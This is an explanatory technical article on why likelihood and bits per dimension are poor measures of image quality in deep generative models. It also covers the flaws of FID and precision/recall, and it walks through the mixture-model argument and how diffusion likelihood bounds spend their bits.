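# Why likelihood is a poor measure of image quality in deep generative models, and why it favours simple images

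## What likelihood and image quality scores measure

A generative model of images is a program that has learned from a collection of images how to produce new ones like them. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over every image that a grid of pixels can show, and it generates an image by sampling from that distribution. The likelihood of an image is the probability, or probability density, that the model assigns to it. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) described the average logarithm of the likelihood as the default measure for evaluating image models. Researchers mostly use other scores, chiefly the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), to judge whether the generated images look good.

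### From pixel values to bits per dimension

An ordinary digital image stores each pixel as three 8-bit whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. A colour image of 32×32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small photographs, therefore has D = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, or dimensions. The number of possible images of this size is vast but finite, so a model can give each one a true probability, and these probabilities add up to one.

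Many models instead treat pixel values as continuous and supply a density, which can exceed one and gives a probability only when integrated over a region. Theis and colleagues explain why this causes trouble with 8-bit images. Their pixel values are all whole numbers, so a model can concentrate its density in narrow spikes at those values. Halving the width of the spikes doubles the density at each value. Because the spikes can be narrowed indefinitely, the likelihood can grow without limit, even on test images, without the model learning anything about pictures.

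The remedy goes by the name of dequantization. Before fitting or scoring the model, researchers add to every pixel value a random number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. A value of 57 becomes anything from 57 to 58, and spikes no longer pay, because almost all the noisy values miss them. The noise also ties the density back to a probability. Write q for the model's density and let Q(x) be the total of q over the small cube of noisy images that round down to the 8-bit image x. Q(x) is a proper probability for x, and because the logarithm is a concave function,

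average of log q(x + u) over the noise u ≤ log Q(x).

A continuous model's score on noisy images is therefore never better than the matching discrete model's score on the original images. Continuous and discrete models can be compared in the same table, with the continuous ones at a slight disadvantage.

The usual unit in such tables is bits per dimension:

BPD = −log₂ p(x) / D

Lower BPD means a more likely image. For a continuous model, p is the density of the noisy image on the scale from 0 to 256. Rescaling the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 changes the units and lowers BPD by 8, so 8 must be added back.

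The "bits" in BPD are literal bits of storage. Information theory shows that a program that gives short codes to probable inputs can store an image x without loss in about −log₂ P(x) bits, where P is the probability the code is based on. A model with a good likelihood is therefore, in effect, a good lossless compressor. An image that scores 2.6 BPD can be stored in about 2.6 × 3,072 ≈ 7,987 bits, compared with 24,576 bits for the raw pixel values. Even a small difference in BPD means a large difference in probability, since a gap of 0.01 over 3,072 dimensions comes to about 31 bits, which makes one image nearly two billion times as probable as the other.

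### How different models supply a likelihood

An autoregressive model produces an image one value at a time and predicts each value from the ones before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the exact probability the model assigns to the whole image.

A normalizing flow turns random noise into an image through a chain of reversible steps. Running the chain backwards turns an image x into its noise vector z, and the log-density of the image is log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|. The determinant measures how much the backward pass stretches or squeezes the space around x. This density is exact for continuous data, but for 8-bit images it gives only a lower bound on the log-likelihood because of dequantization, which adds noise to the discrete pixel values.

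A variational autoencoder draws a hidden code z, usually much shorter than the image, and decodes it into a picture. Its true likelihood is a sum over all the codes that could have led to the picture, and that sum is out of computational reach. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes plausible codes q(z|x) for a given image, and researchers compute the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

log p(x) ≥ average of log p(x|z) over codes from q − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

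The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the proposed codes differ from the distribution that the model samples from when it generates images. The ELBO is never above the true log-likelihood, but the gap between them is generally unknown.

Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise in many steps. Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, set out the standard recipe. Training starts from a real image x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

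xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises, so the image fades into static. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image and the step number, with squared error as its loss. To generate an image, the program starts from pure static and applies the network repeatedly. The original design has 1,000 steps. Khan (2026) notes in *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* that every sampler in widespread use moves steadily from high noise levels to low ones. The sampler settles the picture's layout at high noise levels and its fine pixel detail at low ones.

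The likelihood usually reported for diffusion models is also an ELBO. The noising process takes the place of the encoder, and the bound is a weighted sum of the denoising errors at all noise levels. The common training loss weights every step equally, so a model that minimizes it does not quite maximize the bound. Researchers can also rewrite a trained diffusion model as a continuous flow governed by a differential equation, which gives a density that is exact apart from numerical error.

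A generative adversarial network (GAN) does not compute the likelihood of an image. Its generator turns a random vector into an image, and a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell generated images from real ones. Because the random vector is typically much shorter than the image, the possible outputs form a thin surface in pixel space, and nearly every real photograph lies off it. For some years researchers estimated likelihood by drawing samples from a GAN, centring a narrow Gaussian on each sample and measuring the likelihood of test images under those Gaussians. Theis and colleagues showed that such estimates are misleading. On handwritten digits, samples from the true distribution scored 243 (in natural-log units), while a crude model built by clustering the training images scored 313.

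### Comparing models and ranking images

Researchers use likelihood for two jobs, and it fails at them for different reasons.

One job is to compare models. Here the researcher takes real images that the model never saw in training and averages their log-likelihoods. This average test likelihood has a clear meaning. If p is the true distribution of images and q the model, the expected code length is

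average of −log q(x) over real images = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where H(p), the entropy of the data, is the same for every model. The difference between two models on the same test set is therefore an estimate of how much closer one of them is to the truth, as measured by the KL divergence. Nobody knows H(p) for natural photographs, so a score of 2.6 BPD does not reveal how much room for improvement is left. And the average runs over real images only. The model's own samples never enter it, which is how a model can score well and still generate rubbish most of the time.

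Researchers also use likelihood to rank single images. They keep the model fixed and treat each image's own log-likelihood, the per-image likelihood, as a sign of how normal or well made the image is. The link with compression suggests a problem with this. A photograph of a clear sky takes fewer bits to store than an equally realistic photograph of gravel, because its pixels are easier to predict from one another.

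If the model distribution q matched the data distribution p exactly, its samples would be indistinguishable from real images, but it would still give a photo of clear sky a shorter code than a photo of gravel, as a perfect compressor does. Progress in average test likelihood is therefore no reason to expect that per-image likelihood will become a better measure of image quality.

### How FID, precision and recall work

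FID, precision and recall compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones using features, which are intermediate values that a trained neural network computes when recognizing what an image shows. These scores don't require a likelihood, so they can be used for GANs as well as other models.

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID. The computation starts with Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. Each real image passes through it and leaves behind 2,048 numbers from the last pooling layer. The researcher computes the mean m and the covariance matrix C of these feature vectors, then generates 50,000 images and computes m′ and C′ for them in the same way. Treating both clouds of vectors as Gaussian, the distance between them is

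FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

A lower FID is better, and an FID of zero means that the means and covariances agree. Heusel and colleagues found that FID rose steadily as they added more noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to photographs of faces.

A single score isn't enough to tell whether a model's images are poor or too alike. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) therefore measure fidelity and diversity separately. They compute features for 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images with another ImageNet classifier, VGG-16. They then draw a sphere around each real image's feature vector, just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour among the real images. Together, the spheres mark out the region that real images occupy. Precision measures fidelity and is the share of generated images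 that fall inside this region. Recall measures diversity and is the share of real images that fall inside the region built the same way from generated images. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

The same paper shows that FID alone can miss a large difference in picture quality. Among four versions of StyleGAN, a GAN for faces, one produced good pictures with limited variety and another produced varied pictures that were nearly all defective. The two had almost equal FID scores but clearly different precision.

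### Where the quality scores go wrong

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test against human judgement. It used images from 41 models trained on four datasets and collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants. Participants saw one image at a time, either generated or taken from the training data, and judged whether it was real or fake. A model was rated more realistic the more often people misjudged its images. Except on the simple CIFAR-10 dataset, no common score computed from Inception features correlated strongly with this human error rate. Diffusion models tended to fool people most often, while GANs often had the better FID. An earlier human study, *HYPE* (2019), found a rank correlation of −0.029 between its human scores and FID, where −1 would be perfect agreement.

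Stein and colleagues checked whether FID differs from human judgments because it counts variety as well as realism, while people judge only realism. They measured the diversity of images within each ImageNet class. GigaGAN, for example, was further from the diversity of the training data than most of the diffusion models, yet had a better FID than they did. Stein and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the Inception network. When they computed the same Fréchet distance from the features of DINOv2, a network trained without class labels, it agreed much better with the participants. This improvement may not hold everywhere. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026), which proposes a rival score, reports weaker correlations with human error for both FID and the DINOv2 version, in several cases without statistical significance.

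Researchers understand fairly well why Inception features mislead. The network was trained on ImageNet, which has no category for people, so on portraits it responds to things that do have categories, such as seat belts and bow ties. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) used this to lower FID without altering any images. They drew 50,000 faces from 250,000 generated ones, with sampling weights tuned to lower the score. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, which would normally indicate a large improvement, but the pictures were not clearly better. The distance computed from the features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, fell by only 4.3%. On a dataset of places, FID dropped by as much as 72%. Keeping a subset of a model's samples, whether by likelihood or by another rule, can therefore lower FID without clearly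 improving the images.

Means and covariances also leave out much of what makes an image look real. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, started from random noise and adjusted 512 images until their features had the same mean and covariance as those of ImageNet. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by 512 real photographs. The real photographs scored so badly because the sample was small. With features from CIFAR-10, the FID between two sets of real images is 24.3 at 2,000 images each and 1.99 at 25,000, so FIDs computed from different numbers of images are not comparable.

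FID also depends on the choice of reference images. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that using more denoising steps improved diffusion samples' scores on ImageReward, a network that predicts human preferences. FID also improved on two datasets of faces, but it got worse on ImageNet and two collections of everyday scenes. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) studied the increase in FID on COCO, one of the scene collections, by splitting FID into contributions from separate directions in feature space. A single direction, running from cluttered scenes to pictures of one clear subject, accounted for 24% of the distance and about two thirds of the increase. The generated images had simpler compositions than the real ones, and more steps widened the gap. This simplicity of composition differs from the pixel predictability that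 raises likelihood. A picture of a single shaggy dog on a lawn has a simple composition, but the fur and grass make its pixels hard to predict.

FID may be too coarse to distinguish between the best current models. In *CorrFlow* (2026), a model's FID on ImageNet rose from 1.0235 to 1.0337 with further training, while the distances computed from two other feature networks kept falling.

Precision and recall also have flaws. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, showed that the two scores fail to detect when two distributions are identical and that outliers distort them. An outlier's neighbours are distant, so the sphere around it is huge and almost any image can fall inside. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) shows that a "generator" that outputs only the two training images farthest apart can reach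 a precision of 1 and a recall of 1. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran simple checks on six pairs of fidelity and diversity scores, and every score failed many of them. No score reliably detected a large difference in one dimension among many identical ones. Stein and colleagues found that high precision did not consistently go with images that fooled people, even with the better feature networks.

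The scores can still be useful despite these defects. In the same 2022 paper where they lowered FID by reselection, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider FID highly dependable for following a single training run and take large values as a fairly reliable sign of failure. They warn about using it to compare models that differ in architecture or training. Räisä and colleagues also accept that an imperfect score can be useful, but advise against using any of these scores to decide whether a model is good in absolute terms.

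### The case against likelihood without FID

Much of the evidence that likelihood is a poor guide to image quality comes from models that have better likelihood but worse FID than others. If FID is itself unreliable, some of that evidence must be discarded. A gap of a few tenths in FID between a GAN and a diffusion model proves little about either model, and it cannot show that likelihood is a poor measure of image quality.

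The argument against average test likelihood does not depend on FID. Two years before FID existed, Theis and colleagues used algebra to conclude that likelihood and the look of samples are largely independent. Human ratings also give the argument some support. On CIFAR-10, participants in the study by Stein and colleagues found images from diffusion models most convincing, followed by those from GANs, variational autoencoders and normalizing flows. Flows ranked below GANs even though they compute their likelihood exactly and train directly on it, while GANs have no likelihood to report. This evidence is only suggestive, since the models also differed in size, age and design, and the top-ranked diffusion models do have a likelihood bound.

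FID is computed over a set of images, so it cannot grade a single picture. The claim that likelihood favours plain images can be checked without it, by sorting images by likelihood and looking at them, or by comparing the ranking with their compressed file sizes. FID is useful when someone filters a model's samples by likelihood and scores what remains. This test compares a model with itself, so differences in architecture cannot distort the result. Even with the number of images held equal, a worse FID after filtering could mean worse pictures, less variety or a shift in subject matter. Distinguishing between these requires measuring precision and recall and looking at the images.

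## Why a good average likelihood does not guarantee good samples

Theis and colleagues used only algebra to show that a model with an excellent average test likelihood can be altered so that nearly all its samples are worthless, with its average test likelihood hardly changing. They showed in the same way that altering a mediocre model can make its samples look like photographs while barely lowering its likelihood.

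### A model that generates noise 99% of the time

Let p(x) be the density that a good model assigns to an image x, and q(x) the density under a bad one, such as a model that picks every pixel value at random. (Here p stands for a model and not for the true distribution of images.) A third model combines the two. To generate an image, it samples from p with probability 0.01 and from q with probability 0.99, so its density is

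0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

About 99 of every 100 samples are static. To see what this does to the likelihood of a real image, drop the second term. A density is never negative, so the sum can only shrink:

log[0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)] ≥ log[0.01 p(x)] = log p(x) − log 100

The combined model therefore loses at most log 100 in log-likelihood on any image, and so at most that much on average. This is 4.61 nats (natural-log units), or 6.64 bits. Theis and colleagues credit the argument to a 2015 workshop paper by van den Oord and Dambre.

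This loss is the same at any image size, while the log-likelihood grows with the number of pixel values. Divided by the 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image, 6.64 bits is about 0.0022 BPD. For a 64×64 colour image, which has 12,288 values, the loss is about 0.00054 BPD.

Published models differ by much more than this. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) lists CIFAR-10 results that include 2.55 BPD for MuLAN, 2.56 for i-DODE, 2.62 for DiffEnc, 2.65 for VDM and 2.99 for Flow Matching. The closest two are 0.01 apart, which is more than four times the increase in BPD from generating noise 99% of the time. On 64×64 ImageNet, the paper's list runs from 3.81 for the flow model Glow to 2.91 for its own model, and several neighbours are 0.01 to 0.03 apart. The smallest of those gaps is about 18 times the increase from the noise. A table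 with two decimal places would usually not show the increase.

If a model draws a share w of its samples from a good model and the rest from static, its log-likelihood is at most log₂(1/w) bits per image worse than the good model's. At 32×32, a loss of 0.01 BPD is about 31 bits, which allows w to be as small as one in 1.8 billion. A model could therefore go from 2.55 to 2.56 BPD even if all but one in 1.8 billion of its samples were static.

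A perfect likelihood guarantees perfect samples, but this guarantee weakens very quickly as the KL divergence rises above zero. If a model puts a share s of its probability on images that never occur in reality, its KL divergence from the data is at least log(1/(1 − s)), and equals this if the model is otherwise perfect. To be sure that no more than 10% of the samples are such images, a researcher would have to know that the model is within 0.15 bits of the optimum over the whole image, or 0.00005 bits per dimension for a 32×32 colour image. Nobody can check this for photographs, since their entropy is unknown.

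### A lookup table with convincing samples

The opposite failure is easier to picture. Store the training images, and generate a "new" image by picking one of them at random and adding noise too faint to see. With N stored images x₁ to x_N and noise of standard deviation ε, the density is an average of N narrow Gaussians:

q(x) = (1/N) · Σ Normal(x; xₙ, ε²I)

The samples are as convincing as the training images because they are nearly identical to them. The test likelihood is very low because a new photograph lies far from all of the stored ones. Suppose that ε is one brightness level out of 256, and that a test image differs from the nearest stored image by about 30 levels at each value. The exponent of the Gaussian then lowers the log-likelihood by 30²/2 = 450 nats per dimension, which adds about 650 BPD. A model that treats all possible images as equally likely scores 8 BPD. With no noise,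 the log-likelihood is minus infinity, as it is for the clustering model that beat samples from the true distribution in the Gaussian-window test.

Researchers often check that a model is not copying its training images by showing each sample next to its nearest neighbour in the training set. Theis and colleagues found this check weak. They cut 28×28 windows out of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, moved the window diagonally a pixel at a time, and looked for the closest original crop by Euclidean distance between pixel values. In one of their examples, a shift of two pixels changed the nearest neighbour to a different picture, although the shifted image looked almost the same. A model that stored slightly shifted training images would therefore pass the check.

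The lookup table can replace the noise as q in the mixture. The model then copies a training image 99% of the time and samples from p otherwise. The bound holds for any q, so the loss is again at most 4.61 nats. This works for almost any starting model, including one whose own samples are poor. Two mixtures with the same p can therefore have practically equal average test likelihoods, even though one mostly generates static and the other mostly generates images that look like photographs.

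### Which errors cost likelihood

The average test likelihood differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, and the KL divergence treats the two ways of being wrong very differently. It is

KL(data ‖ model) = average over real images of log [data(x) / model(x)]

If the model assigns a real image a probability close to zero, the ratio inside the logarithm becomes enormous. An unreal image contributes nothing directly to the average, whatever probability the model gives it. It affects the average only indirectly, because probabilities add up to one and any probability given to unreal images leaves less for real ones. Giving half of the total to unreal images halves the probability of each real image, which lowers its log-likelihood by one bit.

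A model of 32×32 colour images that generates static 99% of the time and is otherwise perfect has an average log-likelihood 6.64 bits per image below that of a perfect model. Another model might assign the right likelihood to 99% of real images, but a log-likelihood 1,000 bits (0.33 BPD) too low to each of the remaining 1%. Its average is about 10 bits too low, so the model that generates static scores better.

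A model that cannot fit the data exactly has to make one of these errors, and the training objective determines which. Theis and colleagues showed this by fitting a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of several Gaussians. Minimizing the KL divergence gave a broad Gaussian that covered all the data and the empty space between clusters. Minimizing either of two other measures of distance, the maximum mean discrepancy or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, gave a compact Gaussian that covered one cluster and missed the rest. If the model could have matched the data, all three objectives would have led to the same answer, given enough examples.

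The effect appears in one dimension when a single Gaussian is fitted to two equal clusters centred at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The maximum-likelihood Gaussian has the mean and variance of the data, so its density is highest at 0, midway between the clusters, and its standard deviation is about 5.1. Roughly 38% of its samples fall between −2.5 and 2.5, where only 0.6% of the data lie.

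The Jensen–Shannon divergence permits the opposite error, ignoring a cluster of the data, because it compares each distribution with an equal blend of the two. Since half of the blend is the data distribution, the ratio inside the logarithm never exceeds 2, and ignoring a cluster adds only a limited amount to the divergence. In theory the original GAN objective approximates this divergence, though Theis and colleagues warn that what GANs optimize in practice can be very different.

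Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL divergence, KL(model ‖ data), which averages over the model's own samples. The noise mixture scores very badly on this measure, since 99% of its samples are images with almost no probability under the real data distribution. Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, describe the ordinary KL divergence as biased towards "inclusive" models and the reverse as biased towards "exclusive" ones. They also note that training on the reverse divergence requires the true density of the data, which is why researchers do not simply use it. The ordinary divergence requires only examples.

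### One network trained in two ways

GANs produced sharper samples than likelihood-based models in the mid-2010s, but they also had different architectures, so the comparison was weak evidence about the effect of the training objective. In 2017, two groups removed the architectural difference. Each took a normalizing flow, whose likelihood is computable, and trained the same network once by maximum likelihood and once as the generator of a GAN.

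*Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, 2017) used 32×32 photographs of celebrities. Its adversarial method was the Wasserstein GAN, in which a second network estimates the distance between the real and generated distributions and the generator is trained to reduce it. Adversarial training produced more coherent faces than maximum likelihood, especially in the shallowest network, which learned only locally coherent patches under maximum likelihood. On validation images, the deepest maximum-likelihood model scored 4.27 BPD. The adversarial models scored worse than 8 BPD, so a model that assigned every possible image the same probability would have scored better. All 19,867 validation images had low likelihoods, so the poor scores were not due to a single outlier.

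The same adversarial model gave its own samples an average of −1.12 BPD, which can be negative because a density can exceed one. The model had concentrated its probability in a region with almost no volume, and the real faces lay outside it. Danihelka and colleagues confirmed this by running the flow backwards to recover noise vectors from real faces. Each entry of these vectors should have a standard deviation of 1. The first two entries had standard deviations of 1.06 and 1.03 under maximum likelihood, but 3.95 and 8.96 under adversarial training.

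*Flow-GAN* (Grover, Dhar and Ermon, 2017) ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and added a model trained on both objectives at once. It measured sample quality on CIFAR-10 with the Inception score, which is high when a classifier labels each generated image confidently and the labels vary across images. For MNIST it used a variant, the MODE score, which also takes into account how often each label occurs in the training data. Higher is better for both scores.

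| Training objective | CIFAR-10, test BPD | CIFAR-10, Inception score | MNIST, negative log-likelihood (nats) | MNIST, MODE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.54 | 2.92 | −3,335 | 7.42 |
| Adversarial | 8.53 | 5.76 | −1,604 | 9.24 |
| Both | 4.21 | 3.90 | −3,343 | 9.37 |

On CIFAR-10 the combined objective landed between the other two on both scores. On MNIST it appears to be the best on both, but the two scores in each row may come from different points in training, because Grover and colleagues reported the best value of each. When each model's MODE score was highest, the combined model's negative log-likelihood was −3,122 nats, slightly worse than the maximum-likelihood model's −3,288. The adversarial model's was +26,350, far worse than its value in the table.

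Grover and colleagues also built the lookup table that Theis and colleagues had only described, placing a Gaussian around every training image. With narrow Gaussians, the table had excellent sample scores but a poor validation likelihood. Widening them improved the likelihood but made the samples worse. At a range of intermediate widths, the table beat the adversarial flow on both measures. This result counts against adversarial training as a way to estimate densities, and equally against the Inception score, which does not penalize copying.

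These models are old, and the evidence on sample quality consists of visual inspection and a score that has since fallen out of favour. But they all used the same architecture, so they show that the choice of objective alone can make likelihood and visual quality diverge.

### Whether the two separate in ordinary models

The mixture proves that a model can have a good likelihood and bad samples, but it doesn't show how often this happens, since no one designs an image generator to output static 99% of the time. In an explicit mixture, maximum likelihood training would soon increase the weight on p, because doing so raises the likelihood of every training image. A neural network has no single parameter that sets this weight. Its misplaced probability comes from many small errors, and training may improve the likelihood by thousands of bits in other ways before the last 6.64 bits matter.

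Some evidence points to a close connection between likelihood and image quality. In *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics of Natural Images?*, Gerhard, Wichmann and Bethge (2013) asked people to tell patches of real photographs from altered patches, made by shuffling components of real ones in ways that left their probability under a statistical model unchanged. Observers saw two panels of 64 patches each and chose the natural one. They were right 96% of the time for the model with the lowest likelihood, 71% and 67% for two models with intermediate likelihoods, and about 60% for the one with the highest likelihood, where guessing would give 50%. Within this family of models, a higher likelihood meant more convincing images.

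However, the patches were grey and only a few pixels across, and much of the result came from contrast. When Gerhard and colleagues equalized the variation in contrast between the real and altered patches, the ranking of the models changed, and a model with one of the lowest likelihoods became the hardest to tell from real patches. When they reduced the patches to pure black and white, the ranking disappeared. Theis and colleagues add that all the models in the study were optimized for KL divergence, so the correlation might not hold if the comparison included models trained on other objectives.

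Betzalel and colleagues tested this on whole images by replacing the unknown distribution of photographs with one whose density they could compute. They drew 100,000 images of 32×32 pixels from Image-GPT, an autoregressive model that OpenAI had trained on ImageNet, and treated these as the real data. They then trained autoregressive models and variational autoencoders of several sizes on 70,000 of them, saving a copy of each model every five epochs. Because they knew the true density, they could calculate the KL divergence in both directions for each copy.

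The two divergences ranked the copies in nearly the same order. Their Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.89, meaning that they ordered about 94% of pairs the same way. Models that covered the data better also generated fewer implausible images. KL divergence and FID agreed less, with a τ of 0.70, or about 85% of pairs. They disagreed mostly about good models, where FID could change a lot while the KL divergence barely changed.

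Likelihood is still some guide to sample quality among similar models trained on it, because a large improvement in likelihood usually accompanies better samples. Grover and colleagues saw this in their maximum-likelihood flows, whose sample scores rose gradually during training. Under adversarial training, however, the likelihood got worse as the samples got better. The correlation is therefore unreliable across training objectives, and it may fail even among models that all have a likelihood bound. *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes likelihood and perceptual quality as often misaligned in practice.

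### Where likelihood is still the right score

Theis and colleagues argued that a score should match the intended use, so looking at samples is appropriate when the aim is to make pictures. They did not conclude that likelihood is a bad measure. It is the right score for lossless compression because it determines the length of the code. The noise mixture would be a good compressor, since its noise component adds less than one byte to each file. Shen and colleagues turned their diffusion model into a working compressor and stored CIFAR-10 images at 2.57 bits per dimension, close to the 2.50 implied by its likelihood. This came to about 990 bytes per image, compared with about 1,590 bytes (4.14 bits per dimension) for FLIF, a conventional lossless format.

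The mixture also keeps working in tasks that start from a given image. Suppose that x is a photograph, or the visible part of one, and y is what the model has to predict, such as a class label or the missing pixels. Each component makes its own prediction, and Bayes' rule combines them as

α · p(y | x) + (1 − α) · q(y | x)

where α is the probability that x came from the good model:

α = 0.01 p(x) / [0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)] = σ(ln p(x) − ln q(x) − ln 99)

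The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) rises from 0 to 1, and the 99-to-1 odds in favour of noise subtract only ln 99 ≈ 4.6 from its argument. A 32×32 colour photograph might score 2.6 BPD under p and 8 BPD under uniform noise. Over the whole image, the 5.4 BPD difference is about 16,600 bits, or 11,500 nats, so 1 − α is smaller than 10⁻⁴⁹⁹⁰ and the noise component has no practical influence on the prediction. The mixture therefore classifies images or fills in missing pixels as well as p would alone. When the task is to generate an image from nothing, there is no x with which to reweight the components, so the good model's share stays at 1%.

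## How fine pixel detail dominates the likelihood score

A 32×32 colour photograph takes thousands of bits to encode, but the noise mixture shows that a good generator and one that mostly outputs static can differ by fewer than seven bits. Much of the rest encodes detail that nobody can see. If every pixel value in such a photograph moves up or down by one brightness level at random, the picture looks the same, but recording the direction of each change takes 3,072 bits, compared with 20 bits to identify one scene layout out of a million.

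Diffusion models are useful for studying this imbalance because their likelihood bound is a sum over noise levels. This lets researchers measure how much layout and fine detail each contribute to the bound, and change the balance between them.

### The likelihood bound as a sum over noise levels

A common measure of the noise level is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio,

λ = ln[aₜ / (1 − aₜ)]

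where aₜ is the number that sets the proportions of image and noise at step t. When the two have equal weight, λ is 0, and it rises as the noise gets fainter. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they do in most diffusion models, λ = 10 means noise with a standard deviation of about 0.9 brightness levels.

Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed that the common training losses for diffusion models all have the same form:

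loss(x) = ½ ∫ w(λ) · E‖ε̂ − ε‖² dλ

Here ε is the noise mixed into the image x, ε̂ is the network's prediction of it, and E is an average over random draws of the noise. The losses differ only in the weighting function w(λ). Setting w(λ) = 1 everywhere gives the negative ELBO, apart from a constant that does not depend on the network. The noise schedule determines how often each noise level is sampled during training. It affects only how efficiently the integral can be estimated, not its value.

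Although the weights are equal, the errors they multiply differ greatly between noise levels. A network that always predicts zero noise has an average squared error of 1 per dimension. At high noise levels, a trained network's error is close to 0 because its input is almost entirely noise. At low levels, the network has to separate faint noise from skin texture or film grain, and its error approaches 1.

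Halving the amplitude of the noise relative to the image raises λ by ln 4. If the error is 1 per dimension over that interval, the integral grows by ½ ln 4 = ln 2 nats per dimension, which is exactly one bit. Each halving reveals roughly one more binary digit of every pixel value, and a digit that the model cannot predict from its surroundings adds a full bit to the integral. This continues until the noise is well below one brightness level, when the exact 8-bit values are clear.

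The imbalance is also visible in the weights that the bound gives to individual training steps. In the original 1,000-step design, the bound multiplies the squared error at step t by

βₜ / [2(1 − βₜ)(1 − aₜ)]

where βₜ is the variance of the noise added at that step. Step 2, where the noise is very faint, has about 50 times the weight of step 500.

### Where a diffusion model spends its bits

That original design is known as DDPM, after *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). Its samples were among the best of their time, but its likelihood was mediocre. To find out why, Ho and colleagues imagined a sender who transmits an image in stages, starting with a version that is almost pure static and then sending less and less noisy ones. The receiver has the same trained model, so the sender only needs to send what the model could not predict. At any stage, the receiver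 can use the model to estimate the clean image. The total number of bits sent equals the likelihood bound.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 test images. The error is the root mean square difference, in brightness levels, between the receiver's guess and the true image.

| Denoising steps completed | Bits per dimension so far | Bits per image so far | Error of the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000 | 0 | 67.6 |
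| 500 | 0.007 | 22 | 38.0 |
| 700 | 0.029 | 88 | 24.4 |
| 900 | 0.120 | 368 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.776 | 5,455 | 0.95 |
| Exact pixel values | 3.75 | about 11,500 | 0 |

The first 900 steps account for 3% of the bits and reduce the error from 68 brightness levels to 12. The last 100 steps account for 44% and reduce the error to less than one level on average. Correcting this remaining error, which is too small to see, takes another 1.97 bits per dimension, more than half of the total.

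The stages that take so few bits determine what the picture shows. Ho and colleagues tested this on 256×256 faces by stopping the generation process partway and finishing it several times with different random noise. The faces had little in common when they stopped it at the very start, but stopping it later produced faces that shared attributes such as gender, hair colour, eyewear, pose and expression. They concluded that the noisy image encodes these attributes as early as a quarter of the way through, before they are visible.

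A rough calculation shows how little likelihood a model would lose by handling this stage badly. Consider a crude model that knows the mean and variance of pixel values but nothing about how pixels are related. It can transmit the half-finished image at step 500 for

½ log₂[1 + v·a/(1 − a)] ≈ 0.017 bits per dimension

where v ≈ 0.28 is the variance of the pixel values and a ≈ 0.08 is the value of aₜ at that step. The trained network needs 0.007. Using the crude model for the first half of the process would therefore cost about 0.01 BPD, although it would leave the layout to chance. Many published models are no further apart than that.

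Ho and colleagues presented the staged code as a proof of concept because it relied on a procedure that is infeasible for large images. According to *Scalable Differentially Private Data Compression via Diffusion and Stochastic Codes* (2026), Vonderfecht and Liu were the first to implement it, in 2025. They used large pretrained models, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, and cut encoding time to under ten seconds. Their version is lossy, so it can stop before encoding the fine detail, which takes many bits, and let the model fill it in.

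### A loss that improved the images and worsened the likelihood

Because the bound puts so much weight on faint noise, Ho and colleagues tried a simplified loss that weights every step equally. This lets the network devote more of its capacity to the harder task of denoising very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, training on the true bound gave 3.70 BPD and an FID of 13.51, while training the same network on the simplified loss gave 3.75 BPD and an FID of 3.17.

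Ho and colleagues chose most of their settings for sample quality on CIFAR-10, trained each final model once, and reported scores from the point in training with the lowest FID. These choices probably favoured the simplified loss in this comparison, but they are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference in FID. Changing the loss also helped only when the network predicted the noise. When it instead predicted the average of the next, slightly cleaner image, the true bound gave about the same FID as before (13.22), and training on an unweighted loss was unstable.

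Ho and colleagues' results table also shows a larger mismatch between the two scores for Gated PixelCNN, an autoregressive model. Its 3.03 BPD was far better than DDPM's 3.75, but its FID was 65.93.

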